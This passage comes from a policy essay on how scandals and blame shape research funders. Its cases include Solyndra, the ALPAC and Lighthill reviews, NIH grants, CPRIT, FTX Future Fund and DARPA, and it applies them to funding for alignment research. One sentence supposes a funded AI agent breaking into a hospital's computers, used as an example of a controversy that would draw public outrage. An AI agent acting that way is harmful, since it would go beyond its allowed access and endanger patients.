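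At a hearing on September 14, 2011, lawmakers went through the warnings the department had received (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Solyndra and the DOE Loan Guarantee Program*, 2013). In January 2009, in the last days of the Bush administration, the department's credit committee had voted against a provisional commitment, calling the deal premature. After President Obama took office, the White House scheduled the vice president's appearance at the factory's groundbreaking before the department had made its final presentation to the budget office. A budget official complained by email of "rushed approvals". In March 2010 an outside auditor doubted that Solyndra could stay in business, and in May Obama visited the factory and praised it. Early in 2011 the department renegotiated the loan so that, if the company went under, investors who put in another $75 million would get that money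 back before the government got anything.

Republicans blamed the Obama administration for haste, poor judgment and, later, corruption. Democrats replied that the Bush administration had invited Solyndra's full application in 2007, and that renegotiating had seemed the most likely way to recover the money. Officials had also been criticized for moving too slowly. Kats (2012), in *Evaluation of the DOE Loan Guarantee Programs, including support for Abound*, reminded Congress that two Republican members had pressed the department in 2010 to approve loans faster.

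The fullest inquiry, by the department's inspector general, took four years and was published in August 2015, too late to affect the argument. According to Power Magazine's *OIG*, the inspector general concluded that Solyndra's statements to officials had been inaccurate and misleading, and that the department had missed chances to catch this, possibly because of political pressure. Solyndra was therefore both a business hurt by changing circumstances and an integrity failure, though nobody in 2011 could have known how much each contributed.

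### Did blame stop the lending?

Early in 2021, Quartz reported that the Energy Department's loan office had supported no new renewable-energy project since 2011. The Congressional Research Service's *Solar Projects* (2011) gives one reason, which is that the legal authority to issue Section 1705 guarantees ended on September 30, 2011. Solyndra had announced its bankruptcy a month earlier, and the more common explanation is that its failure frightened the department out of backing renewable energy.

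At the height of the scandal, officials were hurrying to finish solar deals, and their actions that month are the best available evidence on whether it scared them. On the day of the hearing, the department announced a $1.2 billion guarantee for a solar plant in the Mojave Desert, and it hoped to complete nearly $10 billion more for 14 solar companies before the deadline. Of the nine solar projects that ENR listed as having provisional commitments, six appear among the completed guarantees that the Congressional Research Service listed in late October. The deadline alone could explain why the other three do not. However, most of these projects had received their commitments by June, and canceling them would have caused a controversy of its own.

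The department could not issue Section 1705 guarantees after September 30, so any evidence that blame caused the pause has to come from the programs that were still open. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined those programs in *Department of Energy* (2013). It found that the department had not made or provisionally approved any loan or guarantee since September 2011, although about $51 billion of lending authority remained. Under Section 1703, the department had $170 million to cover the expected cost of renewable and efficiency guarantees and eight active applications requesting $2 billion, but none of the applications was close to approval.

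Some applicants told GAO that the Solyndra default and other problems had created a hostile political climate and made the department more cautious about closing deals. Most of the carmakers and vehicle-loan applicants said the bad publicity had also hurt their program, by making the department risk-averse or making companies wary of government support. If companies stayed away, officials could not have solved the problem just by being willing to take more risks.

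Other facts in the audit weaken the case that fear of blame held officials back. Section 1703 was six years old when Solyndra failed and had not yet produced a guarantee. For most of that time its borrowers had to pay the expected cost of their own guarantees, while the stimulus law paid it for Section 1705 borrowers, so a renewable-energy company had little reason to choose the older program. The last vehicle loan had closed in March 2011, five months before the bankruptcy. Applicants complained of long reviews and of not learning their final fee until the end, which would have deterred some of them even if Solyndra had survived. The law article *Beyond Solyndra* (2013) puts much of the responsibility on Congress for giving the guarantee program inconsistent instructions and an unreasonable timetable.

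By 2014 the department had issued its first Section 1703 guarantees, for a nuclear plant in Georgia that already had provisional approval. In July of that year it invited applications for up to $4 billion in renewable and efficiency guarantees, but seven years later it still had not issued any for renewable energy. Experts cited by Quartz blamed fear of another Solyndra, along with high fees, strict eligibility rules, opposition from President Trump's budget director, and private lenders who had become willing to finance solar and wind farms. Renewable guarantees stopped in October 2011 because the law expired. Blame for Solyndra probably helped keep them from resuming, but nobody can say for how long, because there is no similar agency without such a failure to compare the department with.

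### The losses against the budget

A legislator can learn little about a lending program from one bad loan. Kats, a clean-energy adviser and former department official, argued in 2012 that the fair test was whether losses exceeded the $2.47 billion that Congress had budgeted to cover Section 1705 defaults. Three of the program's 28 borrowers had failed by then: Solyndra, the energy-storage company Beacon Power, and another solar manufacturer, Abound. Kats expected total losses of $400 million to $800 million and wanted the program to expand. He was an interested party, because he also sat on the boards of energy companies.

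The Section 1705 budget held up fairly well against loan losses. GAO's *DOE Loan Programs* (2015) estimated the cost of defaulted loans at $807 million, but that covered five projects across the Department of Energy's loan office, two of them vehicle loans. The department's *Accelerating Portfolio Growth* reported losses of $1.03 billion by September 2023 across all the office's programs, or 3.1% of the money paid out. Even if all those losses came from Section 1705, they would equal about 42% of that program's budget.

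Staying within the budget is an easy test, however, because the $2.47 billion was the money available and the department did not use all of it. A stricter test is whether the expected cost rose after officials signed the guarantees. GAO found that the expected lifetime cost of the guarantee portfolio had risen from $1.33 billion to $1.81 billion by November 2014, mainly because of defaults, though it was still within the budget. The vehicle loans did much better. Their expected cost fell from $3.16 billion to $404 million, mostly because the credit rating of one loan improved, so accurate figures can support opposite conclusions about the department's lending.

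The department's defense also caused confusion. In 2014 it said it expected $5 billion in interest payments over the life of the loans, and several newspapers reported this as profit. GAO pointed out that the figure left out the interest the department paid to finance its lending.

The Department of Energy's Loan Programs Office eventually grew again. The department's *Returning to a Growing Portfolio* (2023) described fiscal 2022 as the office's first period of growth in almost a decade. In fiscal 2023 the office issued a partial guarantee of $3.3 billion for rooftop solar panels and batteries. New laws had by then raised its lending authority above $400 billion, according to GAO. Power Magazine's *DOE's Loan Programs Office Offers Game-Changing Possibilities* (2025) reported that by January 2025 the Biden administration had closed 25 loans and guarantees supporting about $60.6 billion of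 project investment. The office grew because a new president wanted to lend and Congress supplied the money, not because the Solyndra loan looked any better in hindsight.

A funder can also lose a program without a scandal or failure. The Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025) proposed to cancel unspent subsidy money for vehicle loans because the program's support for electric vehicles conflicted with an executive order.

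### Machine translation and British AI

Two of the most famous collapses in AI funding followed expert reviews and involved no bankruptcy or misconduct. After a demonstration in 1954, American researchers predicted useful machine translation within about five years. Federal agencies spent roughly $20 million on it over the following decade, largely to read Russian scientific papers. In 1964 the agencies arranged for the National Academy of Sciences to set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to review the work. The committee concluded in its 1966 report that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and that no useful system was in sight.

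Most American funding for machine translation ended within a few years. In 1968 the field's professional society dropped "machine translation" from its name and became the Association for Computational Linguistics. Yet the committee had advised agencies to support computational linguistics as a science, without judging it by its immediate use in translation. The sponsors acted more readily on the committee's criticism than on this advice.

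Researchers who had promised too much got the blame, and funders treated a technical failure as a verdict on the whole field of machine translation. A good rival explanation is that funders had lost confidence before the review. The agencies commissioned it because they were already disappointed, and the largest American project, at Georgetown University, had lost its funding in 1963. John Hutchins, who wrote the standard history of the field, criticized the committee for concentrating on the US government's need for translations from Russian. Work continued in Canada and Europe, and the US Air Force was using a commercial translation system by 1970. The committee was largely right about the technology of 1966, and a funder may reasonably leave a field that is making no progress. If there was a mistake, it was leaving almost nothing in place that could have detected later progress.

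Britain's Science Research Council, then the main public funder of university science, asked the mathematician James Lighthill to assess AI and published his report in 1973. Lighthill accepted work on industrial automation and computer models of the brain, but rejected attempts to connect the two by building general-purpose robots. He wrote that AI discoveries had not had the impact researchers promised, and that methods that worked on small test problems failed on larger ones because the number of possibilities grew too quickly. The council cut its support, and serious AI research continued at only a few British universities. Large-scale public funding resumed in 1983 with the Alvey Programme, a response to Japan's plans for advanced computers.

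In *What Is Science For?* (2020), the historian Jon Agar questions whether one hostile report alone killed British AI. He found that the council had steered the supposedly independent review in its early stages, and he traced Lighthill's criticisms to a lifelong belief that the best research stays close to practical problems. If the funder already had doubts, the review may have been partly an excuse for a decision it was inclined to make. Having an outsider recommend an unpopular cut would also be a well-known way to avoid blame for it.

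These two cases are the closest historical parallels to alignment research, which also lacks agreed measures of progress. If a single committee judged today's alignment methods by whether they could make a far more capable system safe, it would reject many of them.

### Grantees who changed their own research

A funder can defend every grant and still end up with more cautious research. In July 2003 the US House of Representatives rejected, by two votes, an amendment to cancel several grants for research on sexual behavior from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. That autumn a congressional office passed the agency a longer list of researchers, compiled by a conservative religious group. Critics called the work a waste of taxpayers' money, though nothing had failed scientifically and nobody had broken any rules. The NIH defended each grant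 and canceled none.

For *The Chilling Effect* (2008), the sociologist Joanna Kempner interviewed 30 of the scientists and surveyed 82. About half of those surveyed said they now removed potentially controversial words from their grant applications, and about a quarter said they had dropped whole topics from their research. Four had moved to more secure jobs. About a tenth said the controversy had strengthened their commitment to the work.

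Rewording a title may do the research no harm, since the same study can go ahead under a duller name, but it makes the funder's list of grants less informative to the public. Dropping a topic is more serious, and the funder may not notice because it never receives the proposal. An agency that checked only whether it had withdrawn any grants would have concluded that the controversy did no damage.

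Kempner's study has no comparison group of similar researchers who were not on the list, and some who dropped a topic might have done so anyway as their interests changed or grants ended. The survey also relied on respondents' own accounts of their motives, and those who felt most strongly may have been more likely to answer. On the other hand, the study missed other researchers who saw the controversy and avoided the subject. The size of the effect is uncertain, but the respondents' accounts are direct evidence that it existed. Neither Solyndra nor the AI reviews provide such evidence about officials' motives.

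### An agency that survived a scandal

The Cancer Prevention and Research Institute of Texas (CPRIT) had a worse scandal than the NIH and recovered. Texans voted in 2007 to let the state borrow $3 billion for cancer research and prevention. In 2012 CPRIT's chief scientific officer, the Nobel laureate Alfred Gilman, resigned after the agency approved a grant of about $20 million for a business incubator without scientific review. Many of its outside reviewers also resigned. The agency then disclosed that an $11 million grant to Peloton Therapeutics had received no proper review.

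Critics blamed the agency's managers and overseers, and the executive director resigned. In December 2012 state leaders asked for a halt to new grants. In 2013 the legislature replaced the agency's oversight board, required a compliance officer and tightened the conflict-of-interest rules. Grants resumed that autumn, and in 2019 voters approved another $3 billion for the agency.

Peloton's science turned out well. Merck bought the company in 2019 for about $1 billion up front, and US regulators approved its kidney cancer drug in 2021. This success does not excuse the missing review, since an agency that skips review will also fund bad companies, and nobody could have defended the choice from the records. But it shows that an integrity failure in selecting a project is a poor guide to the project's scientific prospects. Canceling every project the agency had funded would have ended good research.

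The agency may have survived because its reforms fixed the fault that caused the scandal. But cancer research is also popular, Texas universities wanted the money, and voters had approved the borrowing. An agency funding obscure mathematics might make the same reforms and still close. The agency's survival also doesn't prove that it remained as willing to fund risky research. Stricter compliance rules can favor applicants with large administrative staffs and established records, so a fair test would compare the proposals it accepted before and after 2012.

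### Private funders of AI safety

Private money for AI safety has been vulnerable too. The FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, began in February 2022 and committed well over $100 million within months, with AI among its main concerns. When FTX collapsed that November, the fund's whole team resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honor many of its commitments. Some grantees had to find new donors, and others faced demands to return money they had already received. FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried was later convicted of fraud.

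No grant had caused the failure. The fund closed because its donor's money disappeared, so the episode provides almost no evidence about whether blame makes funders timid. It does show why research groups with a single patron are fragile, and why a steady public agency can be valuable even if it takes fewer risks.

Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, fits the theory better. In 2024 it withdrew from several areas that Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) had been funding with its money, including wild animal welfare and the question of whether digital minds could deserve moral consideration. It said it had limited capacity and wanted to concentrate on fewer causes. Moskovitz wrote in an online discussion that "PR risk" was too narrow a description of the reasons, and also cited limits on time, energy and attention. Good Ventures did not withdraw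 from technical AI safety, and Open Philanthropy invited proposals for $40 million of such research in early 2025.

Moskovitz and Tuna did not answer to voters or auditors. If even they found some causes too much trouble to defend, removing political control would not by itself remove the fear of criticism. But the stated reasons were mixed, and donors may narrow their giving simply because they care more about other things.

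| Case | What failed | Who took the blame | What changed | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solyndra, 2011 | A company, with misleading statements to the government | Energy officials and the White House | No new renewable guarantees for about a decade | Lending authority expired; fees, slow reviews, later politics |
| Machine translation, 1966 | Technical promises | Researchers | Most US funding ended | Sponsors were already disappointed |
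| British AI, 1973 | Technical promises | Researchers | Funding shrank to a few universities | The council already had doubts |
| NIH grants, 2003 | Nothing | Researchers and the NIH | No grants canceled; researchers reworded or dropped topics | Interests may have changed anyway |
| CPRIT, 2012 | Grant review | Managers and overseers | Grants paused, rules tightened, funding renewed | A popular cause with voter-approved money |
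| FTX Future Fund, 2022 | The donor's business | The donor | The fund closed | The money was gone |
| Good Ventures, 2024 | Nothing specific | No single person | Withdrawal from some areas | Limited capacity; different priorities |

In the cases in the table, bigger scandals did not always lead to bigger retreats. Many of the NIH researchers changed their work even though they had done nothing wrong, while CPRIT received a second $3 billion after breaking basic rules.

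### Which controversies change practice

In *Mapping the Influence of Issue Characteristics* (2020), the political scientist Markus Hinterleitner compared blame fights to explain why some do more damage than others. Hinterleitner sorted them by whether they were salient, meaning they offended strong moral feelings, and whether they were proximate, meaning they affected ordinary citizens directly. The study covered nine controversies in Britain, Germany and Switzerland, and Hinterleitner then tested the patterns on three American ones.

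Highly publicized controversies are the most dangerous for officials, even if few citizens are personally affected. In 2014 CNN reported that a veterans' hospital in Phoenix had hidden long waiting times and that up to forty patients might have died while waiting. President Obama dismissed the secretary of veterans affairs within weeks. Congress then made it easier to fire the department's executives, but it also greatly increased funding for veterans' health care, so blame does not always shrink a program. A flu vaccine shortage in 2004 directly affected many people but caused less outrage. The Bush administration confidently defended its record, and the controversy led to no resignations or immediate policy changes.

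Hinterleitner uses Solyndra as an example of a controversy that was neither salient nor proximate. Few voters knew anyone it had hurt, and it was hard to stir moral outrage over wasted public money, even half a billion dollars. Republicans pressed much harder once emails suggested corruption, but could not prove it. The administration refused to apologize, called occasional defaults a normal part of a risky program and kept issuing loan guarantees. Hinterleitner concludes that the affair had no noteworthy consequences, since no one resigned over it and the administration meant to keep the loan program unchanged.

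That conclusion is hard to reconcile with GAO's finding a year and a half later that no new loans had been approved. They differ partly because Hinterleitner looked for resignations and announced policy changes, while GAO counted loans. An agency can keep a program and defend it in public without approving any loans. The expired law also explains some of the gap, since it would have stopped new loans even without Republican opposition. Hinterleitner's account of how the political fight ended is convincing, but it doesn't show whether loan officers became more careful.

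Hinterleitner's other work shows how to look for such a change. In August 2013 Swiss television broadcast a film about a teenager, known as "Carlos", who had stabbed another youth. Zurich authorities had put him in a rehabilitation program instead of prison, at 29,000 Swiss francs a month, as Swissinfo's *The cost of rehabilitating one young offender* reported. Conservative politicians and a tabloid newspaper demanded harsher treatment of young offenders but failed to change the law, which still put education and reintegration ahead of punishment.

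Some officials still changed how they applied the policy. For *Serving quarreling masters*, Hinterleitner and Wittwer (2022) interviewed 21 officials in Swiss juvenile justice and child protection. Only two of the juvenile justice officials said that their professional standards and openness with the public let them resist the pressure completely. Seven said that it could affect their decisions. Some had become less willing to order expensive therapy, or quicker to punish. Hinterleitner and Wittwer call this "blame-avoiding policy implementation", in which officials follow an unchanged policy as written but use their discretion to make their decisions harder to attack.

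They then checked the interviews against sentencing records from 13 cantons, the Swiss equivalent of states, between 2007 and 2018. On average, 67% of the measures in the data let the young person stay out of an institution or other placement. Each question about Carlos in a canton's parliament was associated with a drop of about eight percentage points in that share. The margin of error runs from roughly 1.5 to 14 points, and the estimate rests on only 12 parliamentary questions about a single controversy. The researchers describe the numbers as weak without the interviews.

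Newspaper coverage alone had no clear effect on the decisions. An apparent effect of tabloid articles disappeared when the analysis included the parliamentary questions. If this holds elsewhere, a funder should worry more about a legislator asking about a particular grant, as happened to the NIH researchers whose names reached the agency through Congress, than about a week of bad headlines. A funder looking for signs of caution should examine which proposals its staff turn down after such an inquiry, because its published strategy may not change.

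Hinterleitner and Wittwer also found that officials with weaker professional training and support were more likely to change their decisions to avoid blame. The juvenile justice officials had detailed guidelines, shared convictions about what worked and, in some cantons, media offices to deal with reporters. These supports limited the pressure, though many officials still felt it. A research funder can provide similar support, such as written reasons for funding a high-risk project and a press office that answers questions about it.

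According to the chapter on issue characteristics, opponents also attack harder when an election is near, when a leader has personally endorsed the project, or when the project stands for a larger political dispute. Solyndra met all three conditions. Opponents attack less when they helped create the policy. A minister who visits a laboratory and predicts a breakthrough therefore makes its failure more newsworthy, while support from several parties when a program begins may partly protect it later.

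By this reasoning too, most failed alignment projects should cause no controversy, since they are neither salient nor proximate. A funded AI agent that broke into a hospital's computers would be both. Applying these categories to AI is an extrapolation, because none of the twelve controversies Hinterleitner studied concerned a research grant.

### What a handful of cases cannot prove

These cases cannot show how often a scandal makes a funder cautious. People remember Solyndra, ALPAC and Lighthill because funding disappeared afterward, and they forget the agencies that carried on, so a list of famous episodes overstates the danger. ARPA-E, a high-risk research agency in the same department as the loan office that backed Solyndra, survived that scandal. DARPA survived the public outrage that ended two of its projects in 2003.

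Seven cases would be too few to show whether blame makes funders cut back, even if they had been picked at random. Suppose funders cut back after 30% of scandals for reasons unrelated to blame, such as expired laws, and that blame, if it has an effect, raises this to 60%. If blame has no effect, four or more of the seven cases would still end in cutbacks about 13% of the time. If it does, three or fewer would about 29% of the time. The real cases are even harder to interpret because they differ in country, decade, kind of funder and kind of failure.

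Budgets also don't show whether an agency stopped funding a field to avoid blame or because it found that the field was going nowhere. To tell, a researcher would need the proposals the agency accepted and rejected before and after the scandal, along with records from a similar agency that had no scandal over the same years. Few funders publish rejected proposals, so most of the evidence that could settle the question is in their own files.

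## DARPA: program managers with wide discretion and short terms

DARPA doesn't publish the proposals it turns down either, but its worst quarrels with Congress took place in public, and its staff have described their methods at length. President Eisenhower founded the agency in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. It has survived failures that would have badly damaged many research funders, and reformers regularly propose copying it. About 100 program managers oversee roughly $3.5 billion a year, and most of that money goes to companies and universities under contract.

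### How a program starts and ends

DARPA hires program managers from universities, start-ups and industry for three to five years, and prints their departure dates on their identity badges. About a quarter leave each year. According to the Computing Community Consortium (2021), a group that promotes computing research, a new manager's first job is to develop a program as quickly as possible, usually from an idea that came up at the job interview. Office directors may want work on a subject, but according to DARPA's account of its own culture (2016), nothing happens until a manager is eager to run it.

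The manager must answer a set of questions that George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977, drew up for anyone proposing a program:

- What are you trying to do, in words free of jargon?
- How do people do it now, and where does that fall short?
- What is new in your approach, and why should it work?
- Who would care if you succeeded?
- What are the risks and the payoffs?
- How much will it cost?
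- What midterm and final "exams" will show whether it is working?

Managers spend months revising their answers, first within their own technical office and then before an agency-wide council. The council advises the director and deputy director, who decide. DARPA leaves the decision to two people because a committee vote tends to favor whatever nobody dislikes. A former manager recalls in *The DARPA Model* that office directors acted as coaches, while the agency's director made the final choice. In the 1960s, a manager also had "two people to convince", the head of the office and the head of the agency, according to an insider quoted in *Ideological and Policy Origins of the Internet, 1957-1969*.

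DARPA then publishes a call for proposals. Government experts review the bids, and a board makes recommendations. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021), managers may use peer review but do not have to, and in effect they choose the projects. NSF's program officers, by contrast, must convene expert panels and mostly follow the panels' rankings. DARPA sometimes overrules its experts. When an engineer proposed armor that would make military vehicles five times better at surviving roadside bombs, the experts called the idea crazy and thought doubling survivability was probably the limit. DARPA funded it and got a tenfold improvement. But DARPA chose this example itself and has not published the cases in which the experts were right.

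Before work begins, the manager sets milestones that contractors must reach by certain points to justify further funding. If the work stalls, the manager, the office director and the agency's director can agree to stop it. DARPA then cuts the contract back to the work already done plus a final report. In 2015 it stopped developing a small rocket that an aircraft would have released at high altitude, because tests showed that the fuel was dangerously volatile. Private companies were also making launches cheaper. DARPA believes that new managers end stalled work more readily because they have no loyalty to programs they inherit.

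### What these rules change for the official

Under the decision rule, an official backs a project when the expected credit for success outweighs the expected blame for failure. DARPA's procedure changes several parts of that calculation, and some of the changes work against each other.

The safe project in the example, which repays 1.2 times its cost, would probably not pass Heilmeier's question about who would care, and DARPA says it rejects ideas more often for lack of ambition than for too much risk. Without the safe project, the risky one only has to be better than funding nothing, so officials could tolerate blame for up to 28% of failures instead of 18%.

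DARPA also rewards some failures. Both test flights of its HTV-2 glider, meant to travel at about 13,000 miles an hour, ended after about nine minutes of a planned thirty. DARPA still named Chris Schulz, who ran the program, its program manager of the year for 2011. Under the decision rule, officials get no credit for a well-run failure, and because failures are so common, a small reward for each would matter a great deal. If critics blamed the official for 40% of failures, a credit of about 0.41 for every well-run failure, a twelfth of the credit for a success, would make the risky project as attractive as the safe one. But one prize is weak evidence of a general practice, and an award from colleagues would not protect a manager whom a senator wanted fired.

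A short chain of approval helps unusual ideas survive. If each approver has a 70% chance of accepting an idea, it gets past two approvers 49% of the time and past five only 17%. But a short chain also makes blame easier to assign, so the funder needs leaders who are willing to take it themselves.

The effect of short terms is harder to predict. DARPA's office directors believe that people who stay a long time grow cautious, and that employees who can lose their jobs only by making a mistake will do just enough to avoid one. Leaver's study of utility commissioners suggests the opposite, because those with shorter terms were gentler with the companies they regulated. Both could be right, since officials who will soon need work try to impress their next employer, and employers value different things. A professor returning to a university gains from having run something ambitious, even if it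 failed. An official on a three-year loan from a ministry might be as cautious as the short-term commissioners. Short terms also mean that many managers leave before the results arrive, which reduces both the credit and the blame they receive, as delegating to a panel does.

Milestones make each failure cheaper. Suppose critics assigned blame in proportion to the money lost, and DARPA stopped every failing project after spending a third of its budget. The risky project's expected blame would fall from 0.72 to 0.24, and its score would rise from −0.22 to +0.26, well above the safe project's. But critics do not always assign blame this way. In 2003 a very small program caused DARPA more trouble than most of its large ones.

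### The Policy Analysis Market

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a given event happens, so the price reflects their combined estimate of its likelihood. According to the economist Robin Hanson's *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*, NSF program manager Michael Foster persuaded DARPA in 2000 to fund research on such markets. One result was the Policy Analysis Market, which DARPA supported through its FutureMAP program and where traders would forecast events in the Middle East. The first 1,000 participants were to sign up on August 1, 2003, and trading was to begin on October 1. The Pentagon planned to spend $8 million through 2005, according to Nextgov's *DOD's misguided bet on the future* (2003).

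On the Monday before registration opened, Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan, two Democratic senators who had been looking for examples of government waste, held a news conference about the market. Dorgan then told the Senate that the market's website listed as examples the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, the overthrow of Jordan's king and a biological attack on Israel. He called the plan "unbelievably stupid" and threatened to end it through the budget if the Pentagon did not end it itself (Congressional Record, *DARPA and the Futures Market*, 2003).

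DARPA canceled FutureMAP the next day. DARPA's *FutureMAP Program Canceled* (2003) gave technical reasons. Traders might lose interest if the authorities used the prices to prevent the events being traded, and enemies might manipulate the market. These problems were serious but not new, and the agency admitted it was reconsidering them because of "the recent concerns". Deputy Defense Secretary Paul Wolfowitz told senators, "I share your shock at this kind of program." He also defended the office behind it as "brilliantly imaginative", according to the Southeast Missourian's *Pentagon dumps plan for futures market in Mideast terrorism*.

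Hanson told Nextgov that the "unfortunate examples" on the website had killed the program. Nobody traded on it, so nobody learned whether it would have worked. The quick withdrawal did not satisfy the critics. On the day of the cancellation, Wyden told reporters that much more needed to be done about the surveillance research in the same part of DARPA (Federal Document Clearing House, *U.S. Senator Ron Wyden Holds News Conference Following Closed Policy Luncheon*, 2003).

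### Total Information Awareness

Total Information Awareness was a set of projects meant to find terrorists by searching enormous databases, including Americans' medical and financial records. DARPA's Information Awareness Office ran it under John Poindexter, a retired admiral who had been President Reagan's national security adviser during the Iran-Contra scandal. The Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs* puts funding for the office's research programs at $137.5 million in fiscal 2003, with $169.2 million requested for fiscal 2004.

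Congress had already restricted the program early in 2003, when it demanded a detailed report and required DARPA to get approval before deploying the technology or sharing it with other departments. Roll Call's *One Defense Program Down, One to Go for Dorgan and Wyden* (2003) reported that Wyden wondered whether the betting market had broken that rule. DARPA changed "Total" to "Terrorism" in the program's name, but Poindexter resigned that summer and Congress cut off the money in September. Government Executive's *Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information Awareness* (2003) reported that Wyden called the discovery of the market an additional incentive to eliminate the program. The $8 million market had therefore helped to end a far larger program, even though DARPA had cancelled the market.

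According to the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003), Congress closed the office immediately and barred any agency from spending on the program or any successor. It let DARPA keep a few of the office's other projects, such as language processing, wargaming and early warning of disease outbreaks. It also made an exception, set out in a classified annex, for tools used in foreign intelligence against terrorism. Secrecy News' *TIA Terminated, But NIMD Lives On* (2003) pointed out that comparable data-mining research elsewhere in the government would continue.

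It did not punish DARPA as a whole. The same law slightly increased funding for basic defense research, according to the Computing Research Association. DARPA's inflation-adjusted budget kept rising until fiscal 2005, when it reached its highest level between 1996 and 2021.

### The Grand Challenge

Six months after Congress closed the office, DARPA failed in front of television cameras. It had offered $1 million for the fastest driverless vehicle to complete a 142-mile course in the Mojave Desert within ten hours. Fifteen vehicles started on March 13, 2004. One crashed into a fence, another went into reverse when it reached sagebrush, and the best traveled about seven miles. DARPA had spent $13 million and estimated that the teams had spent four or five times as much. The Washington Times (2004) reported the next day that DARPA planned another contest, probably in 2006.

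The second race came sooner than that, on October 8, 2005, after a senior Pentagon official approved a prize of $2 million. According to DARPA's report to Congress (DARPA 2006), the number of applicants rose from 106 to 195. DARPA staff reviewed videos of the vehicles, visited 118 teams, tested 43 finalists on a speedway and let 23 start. Five vehicles completed the 132 miles, four of them within the time limit. Stanford University's car won in just under seven hours. The event cost $7.8 million plus the prize.

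All but one of the 23 vehicles in the second race went farther than the best vehicle had in the first. DARPA had an interest in reporting success to Congress, and the second course was ten miles shorter, but the distances were easy to check. The first race was a real technical failure, but after the results of the second, nineteen months later, it looked like a first attempt.

### Why one failure was forgivable

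These events happened within eight months, while DARPA had the same director, rules and reputation. Its general advantages therefore cannot explain why Congress attacked the market and the surveillance program but not the race.

The critics were most likely objecting to what the programs were meant to do, not to their failure. Accurate predictions of assassinations would not have made the market less offensive to Dorgan, and a surveillance system that worked would have threatened privacy more than one that failed. Congress shared the race's goal. Its defense law for fiscal 2001 had called for a third of ground combat vehicles to be unmanned by 2015, and Congress had also given DARPA the power to award prizes. Hinterleitner found that opponents attack a policy less when they helped to create it.

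The race also had practical advantages. Private sponsors and volunteers paid most of the cost, DARPA kept the unclaimed prize, and anyone could understand a result measured in miles. There are only three cases, and they differ in too many ways to show how much each factor mattered.

A later case suggests that it also matters who the critic is. In 2018 a group of scientists and lawyers warned in *Science* that Insect Allies, a DARPA program to alter crops with viruses carried by insects, could look like an effort to develop biological weapons. The charge was at least as serious as the one against the betting market, but DARPA defended the program, saying that the work would stay inside secure greenhouses and that the plan had included regulatory approval from the start. Unlike Dorgan, who sat on the subcommittee that wrote the agency's budget, these critics had no control over its funding.

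Some of DARPA's failures escaped criticism because hardly anyone knew about them. During the Vietnam War, DARPA worked on a "mechanical elephant" to carry loads through the jungle. The agency's director called it a "damn fool" project and ended it before Congress could take an interest.

### Nobody knows how often DARPA fails

DARPA's staff talk about failure with some pride. John Launchbury, then an office director, said, "If none of our programs fail, we're not stretching far enough." But there is no reliable figure for how many DARPA programs fail.

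GAO (2015) tried to determine how many of 150 programs that DARPA completed successfully between fiscal 2010 and 2014 had produced something the military went on to use. It could not, because DARPA defined and recorded outcomes inconsistently. Even an accurate count would have overstated DARPA's success, because the 150 did not include programs it had abandoned. GAO had complained about similarly poor records as early as 1974.

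Nobody has calculated DARPA's failure rate, which probably protects its program managers because critics have no figure to quote. Managers can also claim that a program that missed its goal still produced useful knowledge. But DARPA also cannot show that its portfolio is worth the money. It relies on a few famous successes, which a new agency would not have.

### What a copy would lack

DARPA is part of the Defense Department, which can use what the agency invents. After the first race, its staff consulted senior Army and Marine Corps officers, who agreed that robotics was strategically important. That gave the second race powerful supporters. Military customers are not always helpful, however. The Air Force, for example, at first resisted stealth aircraft, one of the agency's greatest successes.

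DARPA's budget has also held up over the long run. In 2021 dollars, it was $3.59 billion in fiscal 1996 and $3.50 billion in fiscal 2021. In between, it fell 23% by 2000 and then rose 43% by 2005, but managers could still expect the agency to outlast their programs. Some of DARPA's work is secret, but the market, the race and HTV-2 all failed in public.

DARPA's reputation is probably its hardest advantage to copy. The agency says its record gives it the credibility to keep its funding and independence when projects fail. A new agency has to survive its first failures without that record. If each project has a 10% chance of success, there is a 35% chance that the first ten all fail, and a legislator would then have little reason to expect the eleventh to succeed.

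DARPA's reputation did not always protect its freedom. In the 1960s its computing office, which started the network that became the internet, received only 5% to 10% of the agency's budget and attracted little notice from Congress. In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Pentagon from funding research without a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function. The Vietnam War had made many people uneasy about military money in universities, and no failed project had provoked the amendment. Congress loosened the wording a year later, but the pressure for military relevance continued, and Heilmeier applied it to university AI laboratories in the mid-1970s. His questions, which now help managers defend bold ideas, date from this more cautious period. Basic research was still only 3% of DARPA's budget in fiscal 1996, but it had reached 15% by 2021.

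Contracting law also reduced managers' discretion in the 1980s. Managers had often found researchers by calling them and asking whether they were interested, but new competition rules ended that style of funding, according to the Good Science Project. Reformers who want to copy "the DARPA model" therefore have to decide which period of DARPA's history to copy.

The US government has modeled several agencies on DARPA, including IARPA for intelligence, ARPA-E for energy and ARPA-H for health. The Cancer Letter's *ARPA-H would launch 1,000 drugs, Eric Lander promises NIH advisors* reported in 2021 that the plans for ARPA-H called for limited terms and the freedom to start and stop projects at a moment's notice. ARPA-E has used its power to end projects early, which shows that a civilian agency can adopt DARPA's rules. It is much harder to establish whether ARPA-E tolerates failure as DARPA does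 without seeing the proposals it rejected.

A civilian agency can also adopt one of DARPA's tools but lose the speed that makes it useful. The Department of Energy has a program, not a copy of DARPA, that pays some fusion companies when they reach agreed milestones. The *Retrospective on the Design and Implementation of the Milestone-Based Fusion Development Program* (2026) found that milestone reviews, payments and contract changes tended to take months instead of weeks. Many companies valued the reviewers' criticism but complained about open-ended questions that went beyond the agreed criteria. The program also had to wait each year to learn its budget, whereas NASA had all the money for its commercial cargo program from the start. Companies in such a program bear the risk of milestones without getting the quick decisions that are supposed to come with them.

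### Alignment research without a buyer

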